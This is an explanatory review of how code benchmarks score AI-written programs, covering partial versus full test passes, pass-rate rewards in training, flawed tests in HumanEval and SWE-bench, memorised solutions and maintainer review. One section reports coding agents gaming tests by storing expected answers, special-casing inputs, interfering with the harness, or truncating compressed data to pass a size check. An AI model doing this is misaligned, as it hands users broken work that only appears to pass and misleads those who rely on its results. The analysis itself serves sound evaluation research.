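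With this method, a broken "add" function no longer affects the score for "delete". Every function in the starting template returned a failure code, and some tests expected a failure, for example when the input was invalid. An untouched function could pass those tests, so the researchers gave credit only if the participant had also changed the code.

The participants with AI suggestions did slightly better on these measures, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Split testing shows more fairly which functions work, but a submission can score well on it and still not run as a whole. Split testing also needs a fixed set of functions and a correct version of each. When a model writes its own helper functions, as it may in a contest solution, the grader has no correct versions to swap in.

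Build errors are an extreme case of one fault hiding everything else. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, asked an AI agent to recreate a code change at Meta from a developer's short summary. The project files it wrote did not match its code, so the result never compiled and neither of the two tests could run. When other AI agents checked the code against twelve required behaviours, they found three of them. The study's overall score, out of 6, is

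3 × fraction of tests passed + 2 × fraction of behaviours found + 1 if a final review approves.

The recreated code failed the final review and scored 0.5, all of it for the three behaviours. Its test pass fraction was zero.

### Whether a higher fraction means a closer program

Even a suite of varied, independent tests may be a poor guide to how much work remains. A program can be one character away from correct and fail every test, as with Dristi and Dwyer's palindrome function, in which one changed sign reversed the behaviour. A program can also pass most of its tests using a method that will never pass them all.

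*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a method. The task is to replace every number in a grid with the product of all the others, then take the remainder after dividing by 12,345. One program multiplies all the numbers together, then divides by the number at each position. It passes 84% of the tests and gives the right answer on small grids, but on large ones the product becomes so long that the program runs out of time.

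Taking the remainder earlier to keep the numbers small would not fix this program, because the division would then give wrong answers. A fast solution avoids division, for example by keeping running products from both ends of the grid. Another program in Li and colleagues' example took a more promising approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Squaring the fractions of tests passed would not correct the ranking, and the slow program would still score 0.71.

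To find out how common such cases are, Li and colleagues examined 392 tasks on which none of a model's 16 attempts passed every test. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had solved each task, and they asked it to compare every failed program with its correct solution. Some programs were near misses that needed only small repairs. Others were dead ends, which used a different algorithm, relied on a shortcut or were too slow.

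Both dead ends and near misses appeared in 318 of the tasks. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. The figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when the researchers repeated the analysis with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Hiding the programs' test results from the judge did not remove the effect.

The fraction of tests passed contains some information, since the best near miss passed at least as many tests as the best dead end in the other 63.5% of tasks. But the program that passes the most tests would often be the wrong one to repair. The labels are also imperfect because the judge compared each program with only one correct solution. A program that uses a different algorithm may be a dead end relative to that solution but close to another.

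Yeo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare ways of prompting on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. On the easy problems, asking directly for code and asking for a plan first both gave a pass@1 of 60.56%, but planning had the higher squared score, at 70.92 against 67.83. Yeo and colleagues regard such differences as additional information about the quality of the solutions. The higher squared score shows that the planned programs passed more tests, but not whether they would be easier to fix.

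### Rewarding the fraction in training

Reinforcement learning offers another way to check whether partial passes lead towards full ones. A model writes several programs for a problem, each program receives a reward, and an update makes the programs with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be binary, with 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything else, or it can be a pass rate, the fraction of tests the program passes.

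A widely used training algorithm called GRPO compares each program with the others in its group. The program's "advantage", which decides the direction and strength of its part in the update, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a group consists only of attempts 3 to 8 from the running example. With a binary reward, all six get 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a pass-rate reward, the mean is about 0.42. Training then makes attempts 6, 7 and 8 more likely and attempts 3, 4 and 5 less likely. This is a good update if the higher-scoring programs are closer to correct, but a bad one if attempt 8 is a dead end and attempt 3 a near miss.

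Li and colleagues compared the two rewards, keeping everything else the same within each comparison. They trained three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 contest-style Python problems for 768 updates, each using 64 problems and 16 programs per problem. They also tried a second algorithm, RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the results on 403 separate test problems. As usual, pass@1 and pass@16 count only full passes.

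| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward helped early in the first run, but the advantage disappeared as training continued. By the end, it was ahead on pass@1 in only one of the four comparisons, by 0.3 points, and behind on pass@16 in all four. These differences are small. In the first comparison, the model trained with the binary reward solved 231 of the test problems, and the one trained with the pass-rate reward solved 224. The experiment is better evidence that partial credit did not help than that it did harm.

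Two modified rewards did no better. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3% on the first model. Using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as the binary reward alone.

Li and colleagues first checked how often programs passed only some of the tests, because the two rewards would be nearly the same if programs tended to pass or fail all the tests together. In the groups where rewards differed, 47.2% of the programs passed some but not all of the tests.

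The researchers then applied one small update from the pass-rate reward on the same 392 tasks without a full pass, and measured whether the known correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood hardly changed, because some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away. In 225 of the 392 tasks, the reward favoured at least one dead end and penalised at least one near miss. That figure depends more on the judge, and fell to between 84 and 164 tasks in the repeated analyses.

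These results are evidence against using the fraction of tests passed to decide which failed program is closest to success. They are weaker evidence against averaging the fraction over a whole benchmark. Training compares programs for the same problem, so one misleading score can push the update in the wrong direction. Over thousands of problems, errors in both directions may partly cancel out, so a model's average fraction could rise with its ability even if the fraction often ranks individual programs wrongly.

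### Where partial rewards have helped

Other experiments have found ways to make partial credit useful in training. Wang and colleagues also found that the plain pass-rate reward did worse than the binary one, in their case with Qwen3-8B on contest problems. They blamed the large number of easy tests, which let a program beat the group average without progress on the hard ones. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

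exp(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ),

where ρ is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test, and N(ρ) is an estimate of how many tests in the suite have a similar pass share. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours hard tests, and δ is a small constant. Eight tests that 90% of programs pass would together get about the weight of one such test.

VeRPO adds this weighted credit to a binary reward for full passes. It improved pass@1 by up to 8.83 percentage points over the methods that Wang and colleagues compared it with. This suggests that individual test results contain useful information that a plain average can hide. Li and colleagues' failed attempt at weighting used fixed difficulty labels, while VeRPO recalculates the weights as the model learns. The two studies also used different models and problems, so the reason for their different results is unclear.

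Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Their reward gives 1.1 to a program that passes every test, -0.1 to one that passes none, and one tenth of the fraction of tests passed to any other program. The partial credit is meant to protect correct programs when a test is wrong. Adding it raised the score of Qwen3-32B on LiveCodeBench from 67.84% to 68.39%, and made almost no difference on problems from the contest site Codeforces. The protection is weak, because a correct program that fails one faulty test out of 200 gets just under 0.1 instead of 1.1.

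The clearest success comes from problems a model could not solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots. The puzzles used a newly invented programming language. Before training, the model had no full passes even in 128 attempts per puzzle, so the binary reward gave it nothing to learn from.

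The pass-rate reward got learning started, but progress levelled off after about 100 updates, with full passes still below 0.01%. The researchers then tried training briefly with the pass-rate reward before switching to the binary reward. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 further updates, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Li and colleagues saw no such benefit from switching rewards, but their models could already solve many of the training problems. The Manufactoria puzzles also came from a single family, so one newly learned strategy could solve all of them. On these puzzles, rewarding partial passes brought the model to a point where it could find full solutions. Counting only full passes would have missed that early progress. But the rising fraction of tests passed did not guarantee full solutions, and training with the pass-rate reward alone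 did not produce them.

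## What passing all of the tests shows

A program reaches the full-pass tier if it passes all m tests in its suite. In the running example, attempts 9 and 10 do so by passing all ten tests. Attempt 8 passes nine, but on this tier it counts the same as a program that doesn't compile. Adding a test can make a program lose its full pass, but it can't help one that already fails. A correct program can also fail because of a single faulty test.

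### What a full pass establishes

A full pass shows only that a program gave the expected results on the inputs in the suite. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a harness that ran a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Researchers instead run a small number of tests and infer that a program that passes them will also work on other inputs.

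In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest is what the tests check. The next is everything the task requires, whether the description states or implies it. The largest is everything the reference solution does, including incidental choices that the task leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. A program that passes all of the tests is certain to do what the task requires only for the behaviour in the smallest set.

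A false positive is an incorrect program that passes the tests, and a false negative is a correct program that fails them. If attempt 9 in the example crashes on an empty list and no test uses one, it is a false positive. Only one of the ten attempts is then correct, so the true pass@1 is 10% instead of 20%.

### Two ways to count false positives

In the test half of APPS, 890 problems have only two tests and 765 have three. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked every GPT-Neo program that passed one of these small suites. They found that 8 of the 12 programs that passed two-test suites were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three-test suites.

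The researchers nevertheless reported false positive rates below 1%. For the problems with two tests, they divided the 8 wrong passes by the 886 problems, out of 890, that GPT-Neo didn't really solve. The result, 0.9%, is the share of wrong programs that passed. This is the usual statistical definition of a false positive rate, but the share of passes that were wrong, 67%, is more useful to someone reading a benchmark score, who sees only the passes.

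The two figures differ so much because GPT-Neo failed almost every problem. Suppose a share s of a model's programs is correct, the tests accept all of those, and they also let through a share f of the wrong ones. The share of passes that are wrong is then

f(1 − s) / (s + f(1 − s)).

With s = 4/890 and f = 8/886, this gives 8/12. If a model solved 80% of the problems and f stayed the same, only 0.2% of its passes would be wrong. However, f depends on the model as well as the tests. A strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right, so they may be harder to catch.

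### Adding tests to HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how many wrong programs HumanEval had let through. They raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764 and called the result HumanEval+. For each problem, the process had three steps:

1. ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing tests, and proposed about 30 new inputs, including difficult ones.
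2. A program made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more.
3. The harness ran each model's program and the reference solution on every input and compared the outputs.

Some inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for a given problem, so the researchers wrote conditions for 83 of the 164 problems that an input had to meet.

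One of the programs they caught was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The order happened to come out right on HumanEval's few short lists.

The table shows scores for one attempt per problem at temperature zero.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
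|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 7.9% | 6.7% |

These percentages correspond to 145 passes for GPT-4 on the original tests and 125 on the new ones. GPT-Neo went from 13 passes to 11. If HumanEval+ is correct, about 14% of GPT-4's original passes and 15% of GPT-Neo's were wrong. But the original tests were much worse at catching the stronger model's mistakes, letting through 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs and only 2 of GPT-Neo's 153.

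The new tests also changed some rankings. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from a tie with ChatGPT to two problems ahead. Neither change appeared when Liu and colleagues drew random samples instead. Phind-CodeLlama was then already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind on both versions. The fall in scores is the firmer result, since it appeared for almost every model and every value of k. False positives matter more as k grows, because each extra attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass.

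Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. The researchers built a reduced suite with about 16 tests per problem, chosen mainly because they caught wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. It scored 86.0% when they chose only enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution. Covering every branch can still miss faults, because a test can run a faulty line with an input that doesn't reveal the fault.

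Liu and colleagues also found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December 1999 because a condition is missing brackets. The standard precaution for a harness is to grade the reference solution first, but this did not reveal the error because none of the original tests tried such a date. New tests based on the faulty solution would have failed correct programs, so the researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions. Researchers still use the resulting benchmark, HumanEval+. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) scores all its experiments by pass@1 on it.

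### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's functions are short and stand alone. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code as it was before the developers' fix, and it has to write a patch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the two groups of tests that grade it:

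- fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the patch has solved the problem;
- pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards.

The patch has to pass every test in both groups. The second group is there because a patch could solve the reported problem and break something else.

Many SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI released a smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

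The projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so they had no reason to anticipate all the other ways a model might get it wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports notably inflated scores when graders run only the test files that the developers' fix changed. Running all the files has a drawback, because some projects also test for coding conventions, which have nothing to do with whether the patch works.

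### Wrong patches in SWE-bench

Some wrong patches passed because of errors in SWE-bench's harness, which reads test results from a text log. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the harness often misread test names. In one Django problem, a test's entry took up two lines, and the harness recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After correcting the log reader and adding tests written by GPT-4o, they found 345 wrong patches that had been recorded as passes in SWE-bench Verified and a similar subset, SWE-bench Lite. Of these, 169 were in SWE-bench Verified, and the corrected log reader alone exposed 79 of them.

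In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for untested code near the fix. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), while the earlier tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105.

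One of the problems was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed, even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

The top agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

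The researchers inspected all 500 problems and found that in 53, the added tests were too strict because they checked for details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests by hand. Excluding the 53 problems instead would remove between a fifth and a quarter of the rejections, reducing the total to 1,683, or 15.2% of the patches.

Yao and colleagues audited each passing attempt individually. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for any that the attempt seems to violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. If the attempt fails a remaining test, a second agent checks whether the task asked for the behaviour being tested, without using the reference to decide.

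They applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on five benchmarks, and found at least one violated requirement in 34.4% of the attempts. The table shows the three largest benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro contains larger changes in several programming languages, and DeepSWE has 113 new tasks with tests written to judge any valid solution.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Attempts found wrong | Score before | Score after |
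|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

DeepSWE supplied most of the attempts, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. Its high rate is surprising given the care its creators took with the tests. Its tasks are longer, and a longer task probably has more requirements for both the agent and the test writer to overlook. For example, one task asked for a way to assign values to every second or third item of a list, or to a list in reverse. An agent's code worked when the new values came from a separate list, but when they came from the same list, as in reversing it in place, the code overwrote some values before copying them. The official tests used only separate lists.

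The two audits give different rates for SWE-bench Verified, 19.8% and 7.6%, but they covered different agents and applied different standards. The *SWE-ABS* tests start from the reference solution, while Yao and colleagues start from the task description. When Yao and colleagues ran the *SWE-ABS* method on three other benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. Some of the unconfirmed rejections were probably unfair, though the audit could also have missed real errors.

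Part of the disagreement can't be fully resolved, because a task description never states every requirement. When a requirement is only implied and more than half of the models usually ignored it, Yao and colleagues blame the description and do not count the attempts as wrong. This rule is reasonable, but a real mistake that most models share would not be counted either.

### Satisfying the tests without doing the task

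Most of the wrong programs described so far look like honest mistakes, but coding agents sometimes also write code whose only purpose is to satisfy a test. They may store the expected answers, treat the tested inputs as special cases or interfere with the harness. In one DeepSWE task, an agent had to save compressed snapshots of a running program, and a test checked that one kind of snapshot was smaller than another by comparing only their lengths. The agent's code cut the end off the compressed data to make it smaller, which left a file that nothing could decompress.

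The rate of 34.4% covers both this kind of behaviour and ordinary mistakes, so the share of deliberate gaming is lower. The distinction doesn't affect the score, because either way a program that does not do the task counts as a pass. It does matter for improving the tests, because a suite that catches the usual mistakes may still miss a shortcut that nobody thought of. Yao and colleagues argue that graders should therefore write new tests after seeing the attempts.

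### Right programs that fail

The number of full passes can also understate how many programs are correct. One cause is flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. The risk of a false failure grows when every test must pass. If each of 100 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct program will fail the suite about 10% of the time.

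Time limits are a less clear case. The table compares Codex's normal APPS scores with scores that also count as passes the programs that failed only because they ran out of time.

| APPS level | pass@1 | pass@1, slow programs included | pass@1000 | pass@1000, slow programs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 4.33% | 25.02% | 27.77% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 0.30% | 3.70% | 7.94% |
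| Competition | 0.02% | 0.03% | 3.23% | 5.85% |

With 1,000 attempts, counting programs that run out of time as passes more than doubles the score on interview problems. Not all of these programs are false negatives, because programming contests usually require a fast method. A program that runs out of time on a test might also have given a wrong answer if it had finished.

The most damaging false negatives come from tests that demand something the task never mentioned. OpenAI looked for these in SWE-bench Verified by taking the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

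- in 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the solution;
- in 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out;
- the other 5.1% had various other flaws.

One example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue report asked for diagrams to include type information. The developers' fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", which the test file imports by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name therefore fails before any test runs.

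In one problem from sympy, a mathematics library, the developers fixed three separate bugs at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model can fix the described bug correctly and still fail.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, and unfair tests can make a problem hard. Still, 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, or 16% of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% were flawed.

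OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. The flaws included overly strict tests, misleading or incomplete descriptions, and tests that checked too little. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers most often named weak tests as the main flaw.

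The same benchmark can therefore pass wrong programs on some problems and fail correct ones on others. These errors partly cancel out in the overall score, but they affect models differently. A model that often makes small mistakes gains more from weak tests, while one that solves problems in unusual ways loses more from overly strict tests.

### Memorised solutions

The leading system scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified, but no system could score above 83.6% if all 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass. A score of 97% leaves at most 15 problems unsolved, so at least 67 of the flawed problems must have been passable.

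OpenAI's explanation is contamination, meaning the models had seen the problems and their solutions in training. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects that many companies use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

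OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one problem's description and fix from its ID number alone. This shows that the models had memorized some of the problems, but not how many passes depended on memorization. Some models may also have guessed the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code.

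Unlike a false positive, a memorised solution may be entirely correct. The test result is then right, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve a similar problem it has never seen.

### Patches that pass and patches that people would accept

A patch can do everything the task asks and still be unwelcome in a real project. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, worked on three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

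The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure to allow for differences in taste and changes in standards. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

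Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, so they were false positives in the usual sense. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. Claude 4 Opus, for example, passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its patches, because most of the increase was in patches with poor code quality.

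METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This suggests fewer false negatives than OpenAI's audit does, but the sample is small and OpenAI picked problems where unfair tests were likely.

The models in the study had one try and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality. The study therefore shows more about what a passing score means in practice than about what the models could do at their best.

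A program that fails the tests can still be useful. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) had 46 professional programmers compare AI-written functions for HumanEval problems with the reference solutions and rate how useful each function would be as a starting point. The programmers rated 42% of the functions that failed the tests as at least somewhat useful, compared with 97% of those that passed.

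One failing function counted the even and odd digits in a number but gave wrong results for negative numbers. Ignoring the minus sign fixed it. Overall, the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected effort of fixing the code, compared with 0.62 for passing the tests.

The 42% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary failures. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems where the model's code resembled the reference but failed, or passed without resembling it. The programmers could also see the correct solution next to the model's, which makes a small mistake easier to spot.

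Dibia and colleagues asked whether a short function would help someone who was going to edit it, while METR asked whether a finished patch could go into a project as it stood. Even when METR also counted patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so small faults that a maintainer could quickly fix do not fully explain METR's result.

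## What the gaps between the tiers show

Only a program that compiles can pass its tests, so the full-pass rate is the product of two other rates:

full-pass rate = compile rate × full-pass rate among compiled attempts.

In the running example, eight of the ten attempts compile and two of those eight pass every test, so the full-pass rate is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A system whose code compiles only 20% of the time, but passes every test whenever it compiles, would have the same full-pass rate, but all its failures would occur at the build. Splitting the rate this way helps a researcher see whether most of a system's failures occur at the build or in the tests.

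### Where systems lose their attempts

Yang and colleagues published the figures needed for this calculation on PolyCodeEval, their benchmark of 2,590 tasks in five languages. They report how many programs build, how many pass every test, and the average fraction of tests passed by those that build. The table shows their results for functions GPT-5.4 wrote directly from a prompt. The last column is the full-pass rate divided by the build rate.

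| Language | Builds | Average tests passed, among builds | Passes all tests | Passes all tests, among builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 56.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 94% |
| Java | 45.3% | 99.1% | 33.3% | 74% |
| Python | 71.4% | 84.1% | 42.5% | 60% |

Of every 100 C++ functions, 44 fail to build and fewer than four of the rest fail a test. Fixing the logic of the functions that build would therefore add less than four points to the C++ score. In Python, about 29 functions in 100 fail to build and another 29 build but fail a test.

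Part of this contrast comes from the compilers, because many mistakes that stop a C++ build appear in Python only when the tests run. So the two factors are easier to compare between systems that write the same language.

Yang and colleagues also asked coding agents to build 58 whole repositories. In one version of the task, the agent started with an empty folder and a specification. In the other, it also received a skeleton of the project, which had the folders, public interfaces and build files but none of the working code. These are the results for Claude Code:

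| Input | Builds | Average tests passed, among builds | Passes all tests | Passes all tests, among builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 74.1% | 91.0% | 22.4% | 30% |
| Specification and skeleton | 62.1% | 92.2% | 31.0% | 50% |

With the skeleton, the number of repositories that built fell from 43 to 36, but the number that passed every test rose from 13 to 18, so the full-pass rate among builds rose from 30% to 50%. Even if all seven lost builds had been failing their tests, losing them would have raised the rate only to 36% (13 of 36). The rest of the rise came from additional full passes. Codex, the other agent, followed the same pattern, with its full-pass rate among builds rising from 32% to 49%.

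Yang and colleagues explain that a skeleton helps an agent see what each part should do, but also sets a structure that the new code can break. If both effects were at work in the same projects, then within each language fewer projects should build and more should fully pass, but the Claude Code results don't show this pattern when the percentages are converted back into numbers of repositories.

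| Language | Repositories | Builds, without and with skeleton | Full passes, without and with skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 11 | 8 → 5 | 2 → 0 |
| Go | 12 | 7 → 9 | 2 → 7 |
| Java | 11 | 9 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| JavaScript | 11 | 7 → 6 | 4 → 5 |
| Python | 13 | 12 → 13 | 1 → 4 |

With the skeleton, Go and Python had more builds and more full passes, while C++ and Java had fewer of both. Only JavaScript had fewer builds but more full passes, and each number changed by just one. For Codex, no language showed this pattern. So the skeleton mostly helped in some languages and hurt in others, and the overall figures mix the two groups.

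The sample is also small. At least nine repositories gained a full pass and at least four lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time.

### Many tests passed, few programs correct

When Claude Code's repositories built, they passed over 90% of their tests on average, but at most half of them passed every test. Much of this gap arises because even a small chance of failing each test adds up over many tests. If a program has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance per test is 99%, this rises to about 82%.

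Some test suites are far larger. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing command-line programs from scratch. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses ProgramBench, reports that its 200 tasks include rebuilding the database SQLite and that the median task has 770 tests.

| Chance of passing each test | Passes all of 20 tests | Passes all of 770 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost never |
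| 95% | 36% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 46% |

Real test results are not independent, so the same average fraction of tests passed can occur with very different full-pass rates. Suppose 5% of programs crash on starting and the rest are correct. The average and the full-pass rate are then both 95%. If instead every program mishandles the same rare case, which one of the 20 tests checks, the average is still 95% but the full-pass rate is zero.

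In general, if programs pass an average fraction T of m tests, the full-pass rate among them is at most T and at least

1 − m(1 − T),

or zero if that is negative. The lower limit follows because every program that fails misses at least one test, which is 1/m of the suite. An average of 99% on 20 tests puts the full-pass rate between 80% and 99%. On 770 tests, the same average allows anything from 0% to 99%.

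When tests fail together, the rate moves towards the upper limit. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents modernise existing projects, has a likely example. Three agents' versions of a program called tokei passed between 87.2% and 100% of the tests. A fourth built successfully but passed only 3.6%, which suggests that a single fault affected nearly every test.

Dividing the average fraction of tests failed by the share of builds that fail any gives an estimate of the average fraction of tests that a failing program fails. For GPT-5.4's functions, this is about 3% in Java, 12% in C++ and 39% in Python. The Java and C++ functions pass almost the same fraction of tests, but many Java functions fail a few tests each, while a few C++ functions fail more tests each. The failing Python functions fail many more tests than one or two missed special cases would usually cause.

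The gap between partial and full passes is widest for long tasks. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a system of several agents that write a repository together. On 104 tasks with five attempts each, the system passed an average of 48.24% of the tests. Sixteen attempts passed at least 90%, and the best passed 96.88%, but none of the 520 attempts passed every test. The six other systems in the comparison had no full passes either, so only the partial scores distinguished the systems.

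The same arithmetic applies when a task has several parts. In *CoreCodeBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all tests on 63.59% of tasks that required writing part of one function. Tasks in the harder version average 3.85 functions. If the model succeeded independently at that rate on each function, it would solve about 17% of these tasks, and it solved 13.85%. The same calculation predicts 16% for GPT-4.1, which solved only 3.77%, and 11% for Grok-3, which solved 14.46%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the functions in the two sets of tasks differ, but it predicts most of the steep fall in scores.

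### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

The table of 20 and 770 tests shows how a small improvement on each test can produce a large jump in full passes. This effect is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large models have. On many tasks, accuracy stayed near zero or the level of guessing as models grew, then rose sharply.

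In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring may produce these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its accuracy on an answer of L tokens is roughly pᴸ, so a steady rise in p can look like a sudden gain in accuracy. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the formula matched the general shape of the results.

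Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic problems with four GPT-3 models of different sizes. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as size increased when they were scored by exact answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer. When the researchers added more test problems, they found that even the small models had above-chance accuracy.

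They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, relied on one of two scores, exact match or multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. In another experiment, they deliberately created a jump using image classifiers that improved steadily at recognising handwritten digits as the classifiers grew. The improvement looked sudden when the researchers counted a success only if a classifier got every image in a group right, just as a full pass requires code to pass every test in a suite.

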